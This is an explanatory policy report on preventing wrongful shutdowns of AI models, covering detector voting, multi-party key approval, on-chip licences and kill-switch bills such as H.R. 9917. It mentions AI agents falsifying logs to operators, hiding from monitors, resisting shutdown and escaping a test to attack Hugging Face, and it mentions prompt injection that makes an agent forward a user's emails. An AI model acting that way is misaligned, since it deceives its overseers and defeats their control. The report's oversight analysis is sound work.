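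On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might restrict what its models would do. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in her case, but it rejected Anthropic's claim that this designation violated its free speech rights. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

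Lin's ruling is the best evidence that part of the administration was willing to punish Anthropic, but it concerned the Pentagon's actions, not the Commerce Department's order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company, but that doesn't suggest he had any part in it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. That could mean officials punished the company for its attitude, or that they did not trust it to fix a dangerous flaw.

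Other evidence supports the government. The complaint came from Amazon, which had a large investment in Anthropic to lose, although it also competes with the company. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic changed its safeguards but while the Pentagon dispute was still in court. OpenAI was not part of that dispute, but one of its models also went through government reviews, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

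An improper motive is therefore plausible but unproven. Internal messages from the days before the order might settle the question, as might the government's response to an equally minor flaw in a rival's model. But acting on inadequate evidence is also authorised misuse. If officials had little more than Amazon's report, they misused the power even if they sincerely feared an attack.

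## Which technical checks can prevent a wrongful shutdown?

No single check blocks every route to a wrongful shutdown. Taking a majority vote among several detectors will produce fewer false alarms than relying on one, but it can't stop an intruder who types the stop command. Requiring several people to approve a stop blocks that intruder, unless the same faked evidence has fooled all of them.

| Cause of the shutdown | Checks that help | What can still get through |
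|---|---|---|
| False positive | Several detectors that vote | A harmless event that fools most of them |
| Human error | Narrow defaults, a second approver for broad stops, drills | A mistake that the approvers share |
| Stolen login | Approval by several key-holders | An attacker with enough keys or convincing false evidence |
| Forged or repeated command | Signatures, random numbers, expiry times | An attacker who blocks messages instead of forging them |
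| Authorised misuse | Independent approvers, stops that lapse | An order that the approvers have to obey |

Technical checks are least effective against misuse by authorised people, because the shutdown order is genuine. Graduated responses, fallback models and a practised restart mainly limit the harm from a wrongful shutdown that the checks fail to prevent.

### Several detectors and a vote

Industrial plants also have to avoid stopping for false alarms. A plant might measure the pressure in a pipeline with three separate sensors and close the valves only if at least two read too high. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting, or 2oo3. It is a form of m-out-of-n voting, in which at least m of n sensors must signal a problem to trigger a stop.

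Suppose each detector raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet intervals and misses 1% of emergencies, and the detectors err independently. Two particular detectors then raise a false alarm together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Three detectors make three such pairs, so 2-of-3 voting gives about three false alarms per million quiet intervals. The other figures follow in the same way:

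| Arrangement | False alarms (share of quiet intervals) | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1-of-2 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, a designer can make wrongful shutdowns less likely only by making missed shutdowns more likely, and vice versa. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) calls 1-of-2 voting, where either detector can trigger a shutdown, the "safe" arrangement, but it is safe only in the sense that it rarely fails to act. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* notes that 2-of-2 voting, where both detectors must agree, reduces nuisance trips but doubles the chance of failing to act.

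Adding a third detector can reduce both false stops and missed stops. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains why with a general rule. If a stop requires signals from m of n detectors, then n − m + 1 of them must fail to signal to prevent it. In a 2-of-3 system, both numbers are two, so one faulty detector alone cannot cause or prevent a stop.

The improvement is large but may not be enough. With one emergency per million intervals, as in the earlier example, about one in four 2-of-3 alarms would be real, compared with one in 1,000 for a single detector.

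False trips are a safety problem for plants as well as a financial one. Ye points out that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in a safety system, and they may then bypass it. Every unnecessary restart is also another chance for someone to make a mistake.

### When the detectors share a weakness

The figures above assume that one detector's error says nothing about the next one's. In practice a single cause, such as a bad batch of sensors or a careless maintenance routine, can affect all of them at once. Engineers describe this with a number called the beta factor (β), the share of a detector's errors that come from a common cause. If f is the false alarm rate of one detector, the rate for 2-of-3 voting is roughly:

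βf + 3((1 − β)f)²

The second part is tiny, so the result is close to βf. Adding more detectors of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause affects them too. The same formula works for missed emergencies:

| Share of errors with a common cause | False alarms with 2-of-3 | Missed emergencies with 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| 15% | 0.015% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

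If three detectors' false alarms have no common causes, requiring two of the three to agree produces over 300 times fewer false alarms than relying on a single detector. If 15% of each detector's false alarms have a common cause, the same rule produces only six or seven times fewer, and about one alarm in 150 is real.

Ye's formulas for industrial plants have the same form, but they give the rate of false trips over time. With 2-of-3 voting, a false trip happens only if a second sensor fails before the first is repaired. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and a repair takes three days. If the faults are independent, a false trip happens about once in 2,000 years. If 15% of the faults have a common cause, one happens about every 65 years.

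The 15% is realistic for industrial equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, with 15% for gas and fire detectors. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Results varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. The study also counted failures to act, so the share could be different for false trips.

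Nobody has published a beta factor for AI monitors, but there are good reasons to expect a high one. Developers often build monitors from language models, which learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

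These percentages can't simply replace β in the formula. A monitor has only two possible answers, alarm or no alarm, so two monitors that err on the same case always agree. The benefit of voting depends on how often they err on the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that comes closer to this, by comparing two models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce. It too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A monitor built from the model it watches might therefore miss problems that one built from a different model would catch.

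Using another type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models", a different kind of automated judge, and found that errors were also correlated between the two kinds. It could not tell whether the cause was similar training, unclear marking rules or reading the rules too literally. None of these studies tested alarms for a shutdown.

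The usual remedy in engineering is diversity, which means building the detectors on different principles. In a study for the US nuclear regulator, Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined how to do this, including which kinds of difference compensate for which common causes of failure. For AI, the most useful difference is probably in the information each detector receives. In the earlier example, three monitors given only the conversation would all be missing the bank's authorisation of the security tests. Checking a record of authorised tests would help more than adding a fourth monitor of the same conversation.

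### Approval by several people

A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. Meeting both requirements is known as the always/never problem, and it is difficult because safeguards for one tend to weaken the other. A permissive action link is a coded lock that serves the "never" requirement by preventing anyone who has the weapon from using it without authorisation.

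*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, describes how permissive action links reduce the risk of error or malice by requiring several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. The paper cites them as a precedent for letting several parties vote on whether a large AI training run may start. A developer could apply the same idea to stopping a model, but a jammed lock would then leave a dangerous system running, whereas a nuclear weapon with a jammed lock stays unused.

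Multi-party authorisation can improve both halves at once if it has spare key-holders. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker has any particular holder's key, and a 20% chance that any particular holder is unreachable in an emergency. With a single holder, those are also the chances of a wrongful approval and of a failure to act. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three keys, and the switch fails to act only if at least three holders are unreachable:

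| Rule | Wrongful approval | Failure to act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 2% | 20% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.04% | 36% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 5-of-5 | under one in 100 million | 67% |

For 3-of-5, the chance that an attacker has exactly three keys is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², because there are ten ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the chances of four and five keys gives 0.008%. The same sum with 20% in place of 2% gives a 5.8% chance that the rule fails to act. Compared with a single holder, a 3-of-5 rule is about 260 times less likely to let an attacker trigger a shutdown with stolen keys, and it fails to act less than a third as often. Someone who worries more about missed shutdowns might prefer 2-of-5.

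Like the voting figures, these figures assume that failures are independent. If all five holders log in through the same identity service, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker controls it, the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.008% to about 2%, no better than with a single holder. Holders who work in one building may all lose phone signal at the same time. Key-holders also need an independent way to check the evidence; otherwise, an attacker can fake an emergency and get their approval without compromising any keys. If all five report to the same minister or chief executive, that person may in effect make the decision alone.

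### How threshold signatures work

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The sender signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The simplest way to require three approvals is to give each of the five people their own private key and have the switch count valid signatures.

A threshold signature enforces a three-of-five approval rule mathematically. Each of the five people holds a share of the private key, and no one holds the whole key. Any three shares can produce one valid signature, while two reveal nothing about the key. The shares work like points on a parabola. Three points determine the curve, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. If the secret is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis and each person holds one point, any three people can find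 it.

In a threshold signature scheme, each holder produces a partial signature and software combines them, so the switch needs to check only one signature against one public key. The holders never assemble the complete key, since that would put it on one computer where a thief could copy it. However, the finished signature may not show which three people approved the stop, so the developer has to record that separately.

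### Commands that nobody can forge or reuse

The Polish railway's stop signal worked for anyone who could transmit it. Requiring a signature would have prevented forgery but not replay, in which an attacker records a genuine stop command and sends it again later. To block replays, the switch can issue a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accept only a signed command that includes it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) uses nonces so that nobody can use the same chip licence twice.

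A signed command should also specify which model and customers it applies to and how long the shutdown lasts, so that nobody can broaden its scope in transit. It needs an expiry time too, because a stop order delayed in a queue for six hours might otherwise shut down a healthy service after engineers have fixed the fault.

A signature check verifies the key but not the person using it, so the Austin intruder's commands, which came from a valid login, would have passed. An attacker can also block messages without forging anything. TechTarget suggests that an agent that loses contact with its controller could switch to a locked or limited mode. A limited mode is better where a full stop would do harm, because an attacker then gains less by cutting the connection.

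Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide who used the switch. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. A dishonest company could recalculate all the codes, so companies should regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can later check that the earlier entries haven't changed.

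A log can't block a shutdown, but it can shorten the outage. Engineers who can see at once that a colleague's key issued the stop don't need to spend an hour looking for a bug. An insider may also hesitate to trigger the switch if they can't erase the record. But a tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gives its operator falsified logs for several weeks.

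### Licences built into chips

The proposed on-chip licences combine signatures, expiry and sometimes multi-party approval. In Sastry and colleagues' version, an extra processor on each AI chip would hold a signed certificate. A regulator, perhaps through the chipmaker, would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the team behind the Center for a New American Security's operating licence expected it to take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely.

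*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that lets a chip perform a set amount of computation before it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority control licence renewals, which governments or international bodies could then use as a "pause button" for AI development.

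Petrie gives the most detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an operation the chip needs. A block generates a nonce (a number used only once) and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner. The authorising body signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building.

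This default also means that a wrongful shutdown can happen without a command. The chips will stop if the authority refuses to renew a licence, loses its keys or suffers a long network failure. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or even on physical storage devices. Backup copies of the keys in several places would protect against their destruction, which would otherwise disable the chips permanently.

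Longer licences don't help after a power cut, because in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. A data centre would need new licences before it could do any work, and a storm that cut its power might also have cut its connection to the authority. Longer licences also let a stolen chip, or one running a dangerous system, keep working for longer.

Multi-party approval has the opposite effect here, because the chips need the signatures to keep running. With a 3-of-5 rule, the 5.8% becomes the chance that too few holders are available to renew, which would shut the chips down. Three independent attempts on different days would reduce that chance to about 0.02%, but a war or a diplomatic dispute could keep the same holders away every time. Three holders can also stop the chips deliberately by refusing to sign, and one holder can if renewal needs all five.

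Who holds the keys therefore matters more than how good the cryptography is. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests chips could require signed permission from several "governors", so that no single party controls them. An earlier proposal by Petrie and colleagues would require permission from all or a majority of a defined group of governments. The majority version is much safer against wrongful shutdown, though three allied governments in a group of five could still use it against the other two.

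*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many countries would not accept a foreign authority having that power. It rates chip off-switches as needing more research and multi-party control of training runs as speculative. Nobody had built a prototype of such a multi-party system, and one open question was what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

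In 2024, Sastry and colleagues warned that malicious people, or even an AI system, could manipulate a remote disabling mechanism, causing large financial losses and possibly putting people's safety at risk. They thought such mechanisms might be justified only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

There are two milder versions of chip licensing. A RAND report describes chips that fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expires, although most services would be unusable at that speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a licensing arrangement that lets an inspector see what chips are doing but not veto it. This removes the risk that chips will shut down because a licence is not renewed, but it also means the inspector cannot stop anyone from using them.

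### Stopping less of the service

A graduated response limits a wrongful shutdown by making small stops easy and large ones hard. A developer might arrange its measures like this (the approvals and times are invented):

| Measure | Who approves it | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down suspicious accounts | Automatic | Ends after 15 minutes |
| Suspend those accounts | One engineer | Ends after four hours |
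| Refuse one kind of request from everyone | Two engineers | Ends after a day |
| Move everyone to an earlier model | Two engineers | Review starts within a day |
| Switch off every model | Three of five key-holders | Review starts within a day |

Under these rules, the engineer in the earlier example who picked the wrong line from a list could not have taken down the whole service alone. A detector that fires by mistake would only slow a few accounts for 15 minutes. Automatic expiry suits these smaller measures, but if a full shutdown expired automatically, a dangerous model could come back online while the key-holders were asleep.

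Companies that run their own agents can also use circuit breakers, which TechTarget describes as stopping only the malfunctioning part of an agent when it passes a limit, such as a maximum spend. TechTarget recommends keeping all these controls outside the agent's software so that the agent can't ignore or change them.

A graduated response can also be too weak. Colgan and colleagues set out six levels of response, from monitoring to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid, and explain how each might fail. Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop it if it has others that nobody knows about, and withdrawing a model doesn't stop copies running on someone else's servers. Staff should therefore be free to skip levels when they have evidence that a narrow measure won't work.

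### Falling back and starting again

A shutdown disrupts customers less if the developer automatically redirects their requests to an earlier model. This works only if the developer has enough spare servers and the older model accepts the same inputs. The older model must not share the fault, so switching doesn't help if the emergency is an attack technique that works on every model the company sells. A hospital might also refuse to let the older model sort referrals until its own staff have tested it.

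To restart a model quickly, the developer must have kept its weights, preferably in more than one place, along with that version's settings and safeguards. No emergency command should be able to delete them. Some chip proposals deliberately include irreversible shutdowns. Petrie and colleagues' earlier design has tamper detectors that can blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable a chip. This deters thieves, but a false positive would destroy an expensive processor.

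Restarting the model doesn't by itself resolve the tasks its agents were doing when it stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is pending or complete. If they run the agent again without checking, it might pay the same bill twice. The developer could give each instruction a unique number so that the receiving system can reject duplicates. It could also restore service to a few customers first to catch such problems early.

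Drills show whether these checks work. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown exercises that measure response times and confirm that the agent has lost its credentials. An exercise should also include the restart, because a full restart at Amazon in 2017 took far longer than the company expected. A developer can run most drills on a separate copy of the service with no customers, but it still has to test the real switch sometimes. It should tell every shift before such a test, because false alarms in Hawaii and at American nuclear plants began with exercises or tests.

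### What AI developers are known to use

The two-stage detectors that OpenAI and Anthropic use work much like a 2-of-2 vote, because the system raises an alarm only if both stages agree. This reduces false alarms, but the second stage can't catch anything the first missed. OpenAI then adds human review.

OpenAI's Control Room allows a narrow response because it can stop a single research job. Anthropic already uses a fallback model for requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks. The June order was also an unplanned test of Anthropic's ability to restart a model. The company restored Fable 5 worldwide the day after the government lifted the controls, so it must have kept the weights.

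No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it uses 2-of-3 voting, multi-party approval or threshold signatures for shutdowns, or that it keeps tamper-evident logs of them. Some may use these safeguards without disclosing them. A company has good reason to hide its key-holders' names from attackers, but it could reveal how many people must approve a full shutdown and how long its last practice restart took without helping anyone steal a key.

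## What legal limits have been proposed on who may order a shutdown?

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the most detailed American proposal for a legal power to order an AI system shut down. It sets some limits but states no standard of proof or end date, and the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order. A California report of November 2026 recommends tighter limits but has no legal force.

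Current US law doesn't say when the government may order such a shutdown, so officials used export controls for the June 2026 order. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Rozenshtein complains that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the new proposals, arguing that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

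### From owning a switch to obeying an order

The first American proposals required companies to have a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer, before it began training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

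A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. While legislators were still amending that bill, a California Assembly committee analysis noted that its shutdown provision required only disclosure. Unlike SB 1047, the provision did not require anyone to maintain the technical ability to stop a model.

Newsom changed his position after the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026. In September he told state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, Random Lengths News reported. The recommendations go further than SB 1047 because they would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown. Legislators can introduce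 bills based on them from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 in Congress on 23 July. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled by September. The Frontier Act, also from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

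Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of three AI bills, including Kennedy's. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

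Britain's government has rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

The table compares the American bill, the Californian recommendations and the Commission's power. The California column relies on press accounts of the report.

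| | H.R. 9917 | California report | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials, if the developer fails or refuses to act | European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
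| Standard of evidence | None stated | "Compelling evidence", in one account | None stated for withdrawing a model |
| Proportionality | Proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Necessary and appropriate |
| Notice | Company notifies users; no duty to give the company reasons | None reported | Reasons, and a hearing first unless the case is urgent |
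| Stay | Petition to the secretary does not suspend the order | Order applies at once; a court may suspend it | Not automatic; a court may suspend the measure |
| Review | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Court | EU courts |
| Expiry | None | Officials lift the order once the imminent danger passes | None stated |
| Later reporting | Report to Congress, with no deadline | State emergency office investigates each order | No special report |
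| Remedy for a wrongful order | No compensation | No compensation reported | Annulment; damages for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law |
| Status | Introduced, not passed | Recommendation | In force |

### What H.R. 9917 would let the secretary do

Lieu's office published a text of H.R. 9917 dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. Press accounts of the introduced version describe the same triggers and thresholds, but smaller details may have changed.

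The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, for example as a hosted service. Every year the secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would update by rule the criteria for which companies and systems the law covers. The secretary, who can order a shutdown, could therefore also make more companies subject to such orders, but could not widen the definition of an incident.

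Under H.R. 9917, the secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before giving an order, so a forecast or a worrying capability would not be enough. This requirement would have made the June order hard to justify under the bill, because researchers found the jailbreak in Amazon's report through tests, and the bill excludes structured testing. But the bill doesn't replace the government's other powers, so an official who couldn't show that a covered incident had occurred could still try export controls.

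Any action the secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That wording doesn't mention the harm the shutdown itself would do. Suppose an agent causes serious damage at one company while hospitals use the same model to sort referrals. Withdrawing the model might be proportionate to the incident but still a bad decision if suspending one account would have stopped the damage.

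The bill requires the secretary to consider a graduated response, including a switch to backup systems, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about the controls that companies must maintain. The clause on emergency orders includes neither duty. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reduced computing power and the disabling of single capabilities among the controls companies would have to maintain, but under the bill the secretary only has to consider requiring them.

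A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights, which keeps a restart possible. It must also tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. The secretary must report to Congress on the determination behind the order and the actions it requires, but does not have to give the company written reasons or the evidence.

### An appeal to the same official

A company that receives a shutdown order has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and under the bill, silence counts as a refusal. If the company uses its full 48 hours, its model could therefore be off for a week without anyone explaining why its objections were rejected.

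The company can also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order, and the bill doesn't require it to petition the secretary first. The company must file within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

The clause that denies a stay applies only to the petition to the secretary. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power. To win a stay, a company usually has to show that it is likely to succeed and that waiting would cause harm a later ruling couldn't repair. Showing such harm may be easy if customers are leaving, but showing likely success is much harder if the company hasn't seen the evidence. The bill also sets no standard of proof, so judges may defer heavily to the secretary on a question of national security.

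A company that disobeyed the order while waiting for an answer would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $100 million over five days, although the secretary would have to consider any good-faith efforts to comply. The company would be entitled to a hearing before the fine but not before the shutdown. Urgency explains why there would be no hearing before the shutdown, but not why the bill doesn't provide one afterwards.

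Only the company that received the order may petition or go to court, so its customers cannot appeal. A developer that wants to repair its relations with the government might not challenge a weak order, even if a clinic depends on the model.

The lack of an end date matters most when the order was initially justified. The bill does not require the secretary to lift the restriction, or even review it, once the developer has fixed the fault. The company could petition only during the first 48 hours, probably before it had a fix.

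### Does "loss of control" include ordinary malfunctions?

H.R. 9917 defines a covered incident as sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the technology; unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage; the system hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second definition requires a minimum level of harm. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as changing safety restrictions without authorisation or obtaining the system's own weights, but introduces them with "including", so other events could also qualify.

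An agent told to reduce a backlog of customer complaints might close them all without answering any. Its operator wanted satisfied customers, so emptying the queue is arguably an unintended goal. Developers often see failures like this, which are usually more annoying than dangerous. The definition would probably also cover a fairly common attack in which hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into forwarding its user's emails to a thief, because the agent is then pursuing the thief's goal.

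It is less clear whether the bill covers simpler faults. The bank's agent that got stuck in a loop was hardly pursuing a goal, and neither is a referral system that ranks a patient too low because it misread a scan. But the bill's examples include behaviour "contrary to the instruction" of the developer or operator in a high-stakes context, and the hospital had presumably told the system to rank urgent cases first. A company would reply that the example counts only when the system also pursues an unintended goal. A court would have to decide, and the bill doesn't define "goal".

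The definition of interference with a shutdown may also cover accidents, because it doesn't require intent or specify who or what must interfere. A badly written recovery script that restarts an agent each time an engineer stops it could qualify.

Summaries of the bill tend to make it sound narrower than it is. A news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted describes loss of control as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition doesn't require any risk. An endorsement in the office's announcement says the government could order a shutdown when "a serious incident occurs", but the bill requires seriousness only for the damage trigger.

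The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include many ordinary failures of AI agents, and perhaps some plain software faults. The main protection is proportionality, since a trivial incident should justify only a trivial response. But the same official decides both whether an incident occurred and what response is proportionate, which weakens that protection. Adding a minimum level of actual or threatened harm to the definition would help, and would still let the government act before anyone died.

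The testing exemption creates the opposite difficulty. The Next Web notes that the bill exempts red-team tests conducted under controlled conditions, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the incident that prompted the bill, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, began in a test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, while OpenAI could argue that the incident was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle this by stating that the exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

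### California's stricter limits

Unlike H.R. 9917, California's report would let officials respond to an imminent threat before any incident had occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed.

The first of these rules is stricter than proportionality. If suspending 200 accounts would stop an attack, an official couldn't withdraw the whole model, however grave the attack was. The second, a duty to lift an order when the danger passes, means officials have to justify continuing a shutdown. Neither rule works unless someone checks compliance, and officials can easily evade the second if they also decide whether the danger has passed. A fixed end date would be harder to ignore.

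Press accounts differ on the evidence officials would need. UA.News reports that they would need "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or that people might well lose control of the system. CalMatters says officials could act against systems they "deem dangerous", which suggests that their own judgement would be enough. UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet, was relaying a Turkish news agency's account, so "compelling" may not be the report's own word. In court, a judge applying the "compelling evidence" test would examine how strong the evidence was, while a judge applying the looser test might ask only whether officials honestly and reasonably believed the system was dangerous.

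The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that an order would stay in force during an appeal. Both can be true if a judge can suspend the order but an appeal alone doesn't.

After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This goes further than H.R. 9917's report to Congress, which would describe the incident and the order but would not have to assess whether the order was a mistake. The investigation would be more credible if the office had played no part in the order, but the press accounts don't identify which officials would issue it.

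The report also recommends that companies prove they can stop their models. According to Al Bayan, developers would prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, and independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. These tests could also help guard against wrongful shutdowns if they cover partial shutdowns and restarts. An official who knows that a company can disable one capability within minutes has less reason to order the whole model offline.

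### Should the company or the government decide?

Kennedy's bill gives the government no power to issue an emergency order, so a government could not misuse that power under it. Paul still objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further.

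If the decision is left to developers, they may wait too long, because withdrawing a model loses them money and customers. But a developer may also be the only party with enough information to decide well. Its engineers can see the traffic, the safeguards and the less disruptive alternatives to a full stop, while a government department may have only a warning from a competitor.

California's report would require the developer to act first and let the state intervene only if the company failed or refused to contain a grave danger, according to Al Bayan. The newspaper adds that the report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. This arrangement gives a company a strong incentive to offer a narrow fix quickly. It also leaves courts with the new question of when a refusal is unreasonable. For example, a developer that proposes a new classifier when officials demand a model's withdrawal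 has refused the action they wanted but hasn't refused to act. A law should say that an adequate alternative prevents the order, and it should specify who judges whether the alternative is adequate.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical care or hiring, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them and bring them to a halt "in a safe state". The requirement gives officials no authority to order a halt. It is already law but does not yet apply.

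Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission a separate power over general-purpose models. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that test, which is strange because withdrawal is usually more drastic.

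The EU has better procedural rules. Under provisions that the AI Act borrows from product safety law, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. H.R. 9917 could adopt the same approach without delaying the first order.

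### Checks from other emergency powers

The appeal process in H.R. 9917 closely resembles one in American aviation law. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to request a review of that finding, and the reviewer has five days to decide, the same time limits as in H.R. 9917. But in aviation the reviewer is a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. If the board finds no emergency that requires immediate action, the suspension stops applying while the full appeal continues. The board must decide that appeal within 60 days, whereas the 60 days in H.R. 9917 limit only the company's time to file.

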